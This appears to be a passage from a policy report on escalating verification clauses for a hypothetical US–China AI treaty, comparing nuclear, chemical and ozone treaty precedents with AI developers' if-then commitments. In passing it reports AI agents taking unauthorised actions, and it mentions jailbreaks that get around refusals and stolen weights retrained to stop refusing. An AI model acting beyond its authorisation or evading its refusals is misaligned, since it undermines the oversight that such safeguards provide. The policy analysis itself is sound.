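Saudi Arabia's agreement and protocol entered into force only on 13 January 2009 (IAEA, *INFCIRC/746*, 2009), more than three years after the Board stopped approving that version of the protocol. Any amendment needed Saudi consent. Ahmad (2024), a researcher at King Saud University, noted that the country was still under the original text despite significant developments in its nuclear energy programme. The suspension continued because the country had not yet started its first reactor. Under the revised text, a decision to build one would have ended the suspension.

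The change came through diplomacy. On 25 September 2023 the Saudi energy minister announced that the kingdom had decided to give up the protocol. The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* interpreted this as a concession in talks about normalising relations with Israel. According to Voice of America (2024), the formal request followed in July 2024, when the reactor was still not running. Saudi Arabia and the IAEA ended the protocol by an exchange of letters that took effect on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA's *INFCIRC/746/Mod.1* (2024).

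In the best-known case of a self-activating tier, Saudi Arabia accepted the full procedures by choice, before it reached the original trigger and more than nineteen years after the Board revised the text. The tier therefore did not activate itself. Having the stricter tier already written and agreed still helped, because the letters only had to remove an exception and the two sides didn't have to negotiate a safeguards system from scratch. But the case gives no evidence about how the step would work against a government that objected. That is a harder problem, which snapback clauses (rules that restore sanctions automatically) try to solve.

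It also shows the danger of revising the trigger one member at a time. If the drafters of an AI treaty expect to tighten its trigger levels, each member should accept the revision procedure when it joins. Otherwise, governments that expect to develop AI quickly will have the strongest reason to join early and keep the old terms.

### Separate thresholds for declaring and inspecting

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets one quantity threshold for paperwork and another, ten times higher, for inspections. Both apply to plants that make, process or use Schedule 2 chemicals, which pose a significant weapons risk but have some commercial uses. The thresholds are set out in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

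| Schedule 2 chemical | A site must declare above | Inspectors visit above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Other toxic chemicals in part A | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
| Chemicals in part B, mostly ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |

A site is above a threshold if one of its plants exceeded the amount in any of the previous three calendar years or is expected to exceed it in the next one. A plant that handled 12 tonnes of a part B chemical in 2023 and none afterwards would remain open to inspection until the end of 2026. A new activity not in the yearly forecast must be declared at least five days before it starts. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice, stay for up to 96 hours unless both sides agree on more, and visit no site more than twice a year under these rules.

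Because the reporting threshold is lower than the inspection threshold, inspectors know which sites might soon qualify for a visit. A treaty on AI could require reports of training runs above 10^24 FLOP and inspections above 10^25. The largest runs are growing fourfold a year, so a country following that trend would take about 20 months to get from the first threshold to the second. A country could also pass both thresholds in one jump, so the duty to declare planned activity matters more than the gap between them.

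This system works routinely, without governments having to accuse anyone or vote on individual factories. In 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carried out 200 inspections of industrial sites, 42 of them at Schedule 2 sites, according to OPCW (2025). The Schedule 2 visits took about 18 inspector-days each, compared with about 8 at ordinary chemical plants that use none of the listed chemicals. Whether the system finds secret production is harder to judge, because the thresholds apply to what companies and governments declare. A member that suspects a violation can demand a challenge inspection, but no member did so in 2024.

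### Who carries out the inspections

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), an analysis for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Institutional inspectors, like those of the IAEA, appeared in 4.9% of the bilateral mechanisms and 47.4% of the multilateral ones. If every mechanism was either bilateral or multilateral, these last two percentages correspond to 3 of 61 and 18 of 38.

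Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that send data continuously, eight to nine times as often. The analysis suggests the same for AI, with continuous monitoring of compute as the main layer and site visits as a backstop. This is sensible, but the numbers support it only loosely. Several mechanisms often come from the same treaty, so there are fewer than 99 independent cases, and an institution like the IAEA may use cameras because of what it inspects rather than because it is an institution.

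In the data, all ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and sensors, and all seven that ban concealment, are in bilateral treaties. A treaty between the United States and China could copy them. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty has such a non-interference clause, and an equivalent for AI would forbid either country from disguising the heat or power supply of a data centre. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like a multilateral AI treaty to protect this kind of monitoring too, which no multilateral treaty in the data does.

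Their most relevant proposal for a ratchet clause is that anomalies in compute data automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They argue that governments do not request such inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. The proposal would remove the need for an accuser, although someone would still have to define an anomaly. It responds to signs of a possible violation, whereas a ratchet step makes verification stricter for everyone even if nobody has done anything wrong.

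### What carries over to compute

Inspectors could account for AI chips much as they account for uranium. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and each can be in only one data centre at a time. Nuclear accountants compare the stock recorded in a plant's books with what they find, and investigate any difference. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point out that inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from a good measurement of the energy reaching a data centre, though this may reveal only large violations.

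A developer has to plan a large training run, reserve the chips and pay for them, so a government can declare the run's size in advance, just as the superpowers declared planned yields. The rules on late changes would also transfer. If a company raised a planned run past the inspection threshold, an AI treaty could make it wait until inspectors arrived, though 180 days would be a very long delay in AI.

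The right to measure the year's largest tests, whatever their size, may be the most useful provision to copy. A right to inspect each country's two largest runs every year would not need updating, as a fixed FLOP threshold would, and it would still apply if negotiators had set the threshold much too high. It should supplement the threshold, because an efficient new method could make a smaller run more dangerous than the two largest.

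The main difference between plutonium and compute is that a kilogram of plutonium is as useful for a bomb now as it was in 1974, whereas the same number of computing operations produces a more capable model each year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules from 1997 still largely fit, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The small quantities protocol went 31 years without a revision, far longer than a fixed compute threshold could last.

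Recruiting inspectors is another difficulty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The IAEA's formula assumes that more inspectors are available when a facility grows. If a step in an AI treaty doubles the number of inspector-days, the inspectorate will have to recruit and train people well before the step is triggered, or it will not have enough inspectors to use its new rights.

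### What does not carry over to capability

Far less of this experience applies to a trigger based on what AI can do.

| Feature of the older treaties | Compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can count the quantity | Yes, at known sites | No, they infer it from tests |
| A party can declare the figure in advance | Yes, for planned runs | Only as a forecast |
| The thing counted cannot be copied | True of chips | False for a model's weights |
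| The same figure means the same danger for decades | No, because algorithms improve | Closer, but tests wear out |
| A party's own holdings trigger checks on that party | Easy to arrange | Possible, but a rival may be the one at risk |

Physicists can predict the yield of an explosion well enough to declare it, and the other side can then compare the declaration with a measurement. Developers can't predict a new model's score as reliably. If the model does much better than forecast, inspectors would struggle to tell whether the developer was surprised or lied. An inspector who has counted the plutonium in a vault also knows where that plutonium is, but because models can be copied, testing one in a data centre does not show who else has its weights.

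Chemical inspectors also have to deal with civilian use. Many Schedule 2 plants have ordinary customers, and the Convention handles them by recording quantities and purposes and by taking samples. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make chemical inspection look too easy when they treat civilian use as a structural difference, on the grounds that sarin has none while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The more important difference is that a chemist can test a sample from a pipe for a forbidden substance, whereas an evaluator has to decide whether a model could do something dangerous if someone asked in the right way.

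The older treaties also avoid a political problem that the hypothetical AI treaty creates. Under them, inspectors may visit the site of a large test, a large chemical plant, or a country that has uranium, so each party has some control over when it is inspected. Under the hypothetical treaty, the best score of any model in either country determines when the data centres of both are opened to inspection, so an American breakthrough could bring American inspectors into China. The Chinese government would probably find this hard to defend at home if its own country's models had not changed.

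Yet a trigger that applied only to the country with the best model would leave the follower uninspected, and the schedule in Gan's model is based on the danger that the follower will secretly try to catch up. Drafters could combine the two kinds of trigger. A shared capability indicator would start the stricter tier in both countries at the same time, and each country's stock of chips would determine how much inspection it must accept. Under the IAEA's square-root rule, a country with four million H100s would accept twice as many inspector-days as a country with one million.

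## What happened to AI developers' if-then commitments

No state is known to have tied its treaty duties to a measurement of AI capability, but AI companies have written capability triggers into their own policies since 2023. These if-then commitments are the closest thing to a trial of such triggers, because someone has had to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold when a lot of money was at stake.

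### The form of the promise

Karnofsky described the form of if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If an AI model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y, and will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. In the primer's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not deploy the model or keep it.

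The storage condition exists because refusals can fail in two ways. Users can "jailbreak" a model by writing prompts that get around its refusals, and anyone who steals the weights can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses.

By mid-2024, sixteen companies had announced that they would write frameworks along these lines. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's framework that removed the company's promise to pause.

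### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. If a model reached a capability threshold before the next level of safeguards was ready, Anthropic would pause. As late as 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

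Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version found, includes a log of changes. The table lists the changes that affected the triggers or their consequences.

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Original policy |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | A general case that a model is far from a threshold replaces preset tests |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | The threshold for AI research splits in two |
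| May 2025 | 2.2 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | The pause commitment goes, and a single threshold for AI research replaces the two |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | The research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons changes |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | The research threshold excludes AI help that only offsets a slowdown |

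Version 2.0 removed two features that a ratchet clause would need. In the original policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompted more tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered called for ASL-3. Anthropic may well have been right, but it would now have to decide whether to tighten safeguards when a model reached the threshold.

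Anthropic also dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold. The buffer served the same purpose as setting a trigger below the level of concern. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number. Effective compute combines the size of training runs with the efficiency of algorithms. If the buffer refers to effective compute, and effective compute grows ninefold a year, the buffer would have given just under ten months' notice.

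The company had already missed some of its own requirements. In a review of the first year, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that one round of testing finished three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic had a sensible reason for the change, since rushing made the tests worse. Two rival governments could not resolve a missed deadline so easily, because the one that had met it might suspect the other's motives.

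The policy worked as intended in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards even though it could not say for certain whether its models had passed the threshold for helping people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. To comply, it had developed more accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) later described the cost to the company as reasonable.

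Even this success was incomplete. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it activated the safeguards, arguing that this threat came mostly from jailbreaks and not from theft by a few employees. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company later disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in its classifiers. A ratchet clause would face the same problem if a new tier took effect on the agreed date but some of its monitoring equipment did not work.

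### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, it wrote that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy for a pass to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 131 days, the newest models at the end of a six-month trial can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the newest models could at the start.

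Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would also persuade governments and other developers to act. Its uncertainty made the case for action hard to argue, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company concluded that government engagement was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds". This is evidence against waiting for political will instead of writing the steps into a treaty.

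Anthropic also doubted that it could provide the strictest safeguards by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that security that could stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If a model needed such security, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause until it was in place, while its rivals continued. Anthropic argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace of AI development and that it would lose its ability to do safety research.

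If crossing a threshold leads to a long pause, a company also has a reason not to declare it crossed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, lists this incentive as another justification for the rewrite. When the evidence is ambiguous, a company can avoid declaring the threshold crossed without lying, simply by continuing to ask for more evidence.

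The threshold for AI research shows how this could happen, but doesn't prove that it did. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned AI to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a more demanding one.

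Anthropic had already responded to the problem by promising to write sabotage risk reports for stronger models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. But METR, the outside reviewer of Anthropic's next report on automated research, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

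### A change of default

The pause had been conditional from the start. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund describe how the second version broadened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it would also have to press the US government to regulate.

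Both the old policy and the new one depend on what rivals do, but the default has changed. Strict safeguards used to apply unless Anthropic invoked the exception. Now Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stricter ones only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. A ratchet clause that takes effect unless both states agree to postpone it is like the old policy without the exception, while a treaty that lets the states discuss inspections after an AI system crosses a capability threshold is like the new policy.

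Under version 3.4, Anthropic would delay development in two cases. The first is if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

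Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, although Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. Companies have no inspectors in one another's data centres. Verification would help developers act on these commitments, because a developer can't match its competitors' safeguards without knowing what they are.

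### Declaring the research threshold crossed

Under Anthropic's current policy, AI can cross the research threshold in two ways. Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, which is two years of progress in one.

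Under the July revision, AI does not meet the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, from one threefold gain a year to two, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might just continue, whereas it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the threshold three times in 2026, in February, April and July.

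In the autumn Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this.

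When benchmarks lag behind capabilities, a trigger based on expectations can fire before they catch up. But the judgement is harder for outsiders to check. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. A treaty with an "observe or expect" clause would have to settle whose forecast counts, and a government that disliked the result could always produce a forecast of slower progress.

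METR considers it plausible that AI had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, in which case the declaration came almost four months late. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that AI had not crossed it by then. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, so a late declaration would not necessarily have done damage.

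Crossing the threshold triggers Anthropic's company plan, which includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better internal attempts to defeat its safeguards. An independent expert must review a risk report if the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop any training. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

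In February Anthropic set itself the non-binding goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. So non-binding goals can produce results, at least when the company has the technology and the work doesn't delay its models.

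### A pause after the promise to pause was gone

On 30 November, 20 days after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had not suffered a security incident and had no credible concern about one. Anthropic might extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

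Anthropic's delay supports its claim that it can still pause without a rule that forces it to. The delay is weaker evidence that if-then commitments work, since Anthropic presented it as voluntary rather than required by its policy. A rival could not have predicted the delay from the policy or objected if it had not happened, and a treaty's main purpose is to provide that predictability.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic accepted for itself, which gives a rough idea of how much more caution a company might accept if its rivals had to do the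 same. Amodei called even the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Critics and defenders

Williams and Freund reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny, and keeping it would have credibly warned everyone else. They doubt that a report would get the same attention if it concluded that the risk was too high but justified deployment anyway.

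Trust also suffered, because many people had understood the pause as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken their own, perhaps without adding more transparency in return. Anthropic's new reports also depend largely on what it chooses to disclose.

Williams and Freund's view became more positive after a closer look. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it formally and used the exception later. In the second case, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred a company that admitted its constraints and explained its decisions. The risk reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the company did not lower any existing safeguards.

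The defence is persuasive as an argument about honesty, but it also implies that a promise to pause gives little protection if the company can withdraw it before keeping it becomes difficult. Anthropic restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and announced less than nine months later that the research threshold had been met.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic hopes its example will start a "race to the top" in which competitors copy its safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this example also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, which does more harm than good if even the best safety practices are inadequate. The disagreement is largely about whether careful work can make the risks very small, as Anthropic believes.

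The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes the broader complaint that AI has already passed earlier warning signs without a response. This is partly true. Anthropic itself found that governments had not reacted as models approached its thresholds. But Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were a response, and a warning sign chosen years ago may have been a poor one. Anthropic came to think this of its original threshold for self-copying models. The complaint is strongest where a developer accepted a threshold beforehand and changed it once models came close.

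### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading frameworks also let the company judge its own models. Under its first Preparedness Framework (December 2023), described in Karnofsky's primer, OpenAI scored each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It could deploy a model only if the model scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework named the capability levels that mattered but let the company choose safeguards case by case. If a model reached a threshold too early, Google DeepMind would put it on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The second option left the company considerable room to continue.

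Revisions in 2025 were more open about how rivals might affect the commitments. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. OpenAI's leadership decides after a recommendation from an internal safety group. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause is more demanding because it sets conditions for any relaxation. Still, all three companies have concluded that they might not keep the strictest safeguards if their competitors don't.

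International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August 2026 after concluding that it could pose critical cybersecurity risks. "Critical" is also the highest level in OpenAI's framework, and the 2023 version required development to stop at that level, so OpenAI may have been keeping an if-then commitment. Anthropic paused some training and evaluations around the same time, after its agents took unauthorised actions. Companies do sometimes stop, but they have been less willing to promise in advance that they will.

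### What a treaty would change

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with the ratchet clause in the hypothetical treaty between two states.

| | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Ratchet clause |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The company | Both states |
| Judge | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | A joint panel |
| Consequence | Security work, reports and sometimes outside review, with a delay in two scenarios | Stricter verification in both states |
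| Power to amend | The company's board, after consulting an oversight trust | Both states together |
| Reciprocity | The strongest duties depend on what competitors do | Both states tighten at the same time |
| Penalty | Damage to reputation | The other state may retaliate or leave |

Developers' power to amend their own rules unilaterally did the most to weaken their promises. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A treaty would remove the power to amend the rules unilaterally, because a government that found a threshold inconvenient would need its rival's consent to change it.

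Reciprocity would also weaken the argument that caution only helps careless competitors. If AI crosses the trigger level, both states admit more inspectors, so neither falls behind the other by complying. This works only among members, because a third country with advanced AI and no inspectors would leave them facing the same dilemma as Anthropic.

A joint panel would still face ambiguous thresholds and slow laboratory trials, because it would have the same tests as the companies. States would also still have a reason not to disclose that they had crossed a threshold, though it might be weaker because stricter inspection is less of a burden than a pause. Anthropic activated ASL-3 despite its doubts when the burden was reasonable, and never fully defined the levels above it, which it expected to be far more burdensome. Drafters should probably prefer several manageable steps to one that a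 government would try hard to avoid.

Some higher tiers may also depend on technology that does not exist yet, as Anthropic's did. An if-then commitment can speed up the development of that technology, as it did with the classifiers, but it can't guarantee that the technology will be ready on time, so each tier still needs a fallback.

Mistakes could also be harder to correct in a treaty than in a company policy. At least some of Anthropic's three revisions of the research threshold fixed real problems, even though the revisions look suspicious from outside. Version 3.0, for example, left it unclear whether AI had to double the pace of progress or only the productivity of researchers. If two rival states had signed a treaty with that wording, each could have insisted on the reading that suited it. They would need a way to clarify definitions quickly without letting either side weaken them.

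### Promises that became legal duties

Governments have started to give the companies' promises some legal force. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act require or expect developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must also follow its own framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate compliance document for its legal duties, so the law does not necessarily make its Responsible Scaling Policy enforceable.

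The duties that the EU's AI Act and SB 53 place on developers mostly do not rise with capability. The AI Act has one automatic step. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the model's developer takes on additional duties. SB 53 uses a similar threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Above those thresholds, safeguards become stricter mainly because the developer's own framework requires it.

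Some proposals would go further. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of publishing a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risk increases. Anthropic's own draft bill leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the proposed FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would be better than no bill, given how many state laws it would override. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which is part of that speed limit, comes closest to an automatic step because a significantly more powerful model would trigger it without a new vote. However, the wait would not get longer as models improved.

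## Making a step take effect without a new negotiation

By the time there is good evidence that AI calls for stricter inspection, one country will probably be ahead and know it. Suppose inspection would then be worth 5 to the country behind, which learns what its rival is doing, and −3 to the leader, which spends money and loses secrets. Before either knows who will lead, each might think it has an even chance. A clause requiring inspection then has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1 for each country, so both would sign. Once one of them is ahead, the same inspection is worth −3 to it, and it can refuse.

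The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the countries have to sign early. A country gains from the clause only if it thinks its chance of leading is below 5/8. American officials who share Bessent's confidence in a technological lead may already think the United States' chance is higher, and the country would then want something else in return.

The follower could also offer the leader a trade concession later in exchange for its consent. A concession worth 4 would leave both better off than no inspection. But the leader can exaggerate how much it would lose from inspection, the follower can't check, and the leader benefits from a long negotiation.

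Oliver Hart and John Moore analysed a commercial version of this problem in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). A buyer and a seller can both see how conditions have changed, but a court cannot, so they can't write a contract that depends on those conditions. They renegotiate instead, and what each gets depends on what the contract prescribes if talks fail. Because each expects to share the benefits of its investment with the other, both invest too little beforehand. A state in the same position would have little reason to train inspectors or build equipment for a tier that its rival could later refuse.

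*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, examines how treaties handle uncertainty. States that don't know how a treaty's benefits will be divided can limit its duration and renegotiate once they have learned more. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. Planned renegotiation lets states correct a bad bargain, but it would help less with AI inspection, because the state leading in AI would still have the same reason to refuse stricter inspection.

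### What "automatic" means

Two states that wrote a treaty can always agree to set it aside, so no clause can force a step on both of them. Making a step automatic only changes who has to act to stop it.

An automatic step therefore doesn't force the two states to carry out inspections that harm the leader more than they help the follower. If an inspection is worth 2 to the follower and harms the leader by 3, the leader can offer a concession worth 2.5 in exchange for a waiver, and both gain. If the inspection is worth 5 to the follower, the leader would have to offer at least 5 to avoid a harm of 3, so the inspection goes ahead.

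The default also has to depend on something a third party can establish. If a clause took effect "when AI becomes dangerous", either government could deny that this had happened, even if both privately believed it. Test scores and chip counts are cruder measures, but a panel can publish them.

### Five default rules

The examples in the table come from the draft AI treaty, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a UN resolution on Iran, and the EU's AI Act.

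| Rule | If nobody acts | What stops the step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous approval | No step | One refusal | Council decisions in the draft AI treaty |
| Qualified majority | No step | A large enough minority | Later changes to the Montreal Protocol's limits |
| Tacit acceptance | The step takes effect after a set period | Enough objections in time | Changes to the EU's compute threshold, once proposed |
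| Technical body's finding | No step until the body reports | The body finds otherwise or never reports | The lifting of UN sanctions on Iran |
| Stands unless reversed | The step takes effect | A vote to reverse it | The Montreal Protocol's original 50% cut, and the return of sanctions on Iran |

In a treaty between two states, several of these rules are equivalent. A two-thirds majority requires both parties, so it is the same as unanimity. If one objection can block a step, tacit acceptance also amounts to unanimity, with a deadline for objecting. If blocking takes two objections, the step takes effect unless both states object. American and Chinese negotiators would therefore decide whether both states or neither should have a veto, and how much to leave to a technical body.

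*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty in which challenge inspections require the Executive Council's consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block a surprise inspection of its own data centres.

A technical body can avoid that deadlock if the parties agree beforehand what its report will trigger. The UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran this way in January 2016. The Security Council had already decided that these sanctions would end once the IAEA's director general reported that Iran had taken certain steps, so the Council did not have to vote again. The weakness is that somebody has to appoint and pay the body and give it access to the evidence.

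### Binding the countries that voted no

The Montreal Protocol has used two of the rules. Its 1987 text, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, required countries to cut their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals in stages. A cut to half of 1986 levels would apply from mid-1998 "unless the Parties decide otherwise". Stopping that cut required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, and that majority had to account for two-thirds of total consumption. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore have kept the cut in place even if all the others voted to stop it.

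This rule was never tested, because by 1992 the parties had agreed that richer countries would end production of these chemicals by 1996, before the 50% cut was due. The Protocol shows that states will sign such a default, but not that it would take effect if a state were determined to block it.

The parties set that faster timetable through Article 2(9), which lets them adjust the limits without amending the treaty. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus and, if they fail, can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority. Originally that majority also had to represent at least half of consumption. An amendment published by UNEP replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties.

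The decision then binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Under the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it takes effect six months after the UN circulates it, unless the decision sets another date.

This is quick for a treaty but slow compared with AI progress. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the six months' notice beforehand, the procedure took at least 14 months. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more than ninefold in that time.

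Article 2(9) also covers only chemicals that the treaty already controls. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Under an AI treaty that followed this model, the parties could lower a compute threshold by majority vote, but they would need an amendment to add a kind of inspection that the original text did not include.

### A sanctions rule built to defeat a veto

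Each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. This was a problem for the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could veto new sanctions. But if the old sanctions stayed in place until the Council voted to end them, the United States could keep them forever by vetoing that vote. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) calls this second power a "reverse veto", a term from the lawyer David Caron. The United States had used it in the 1990s to keep sanctions on Iraq.

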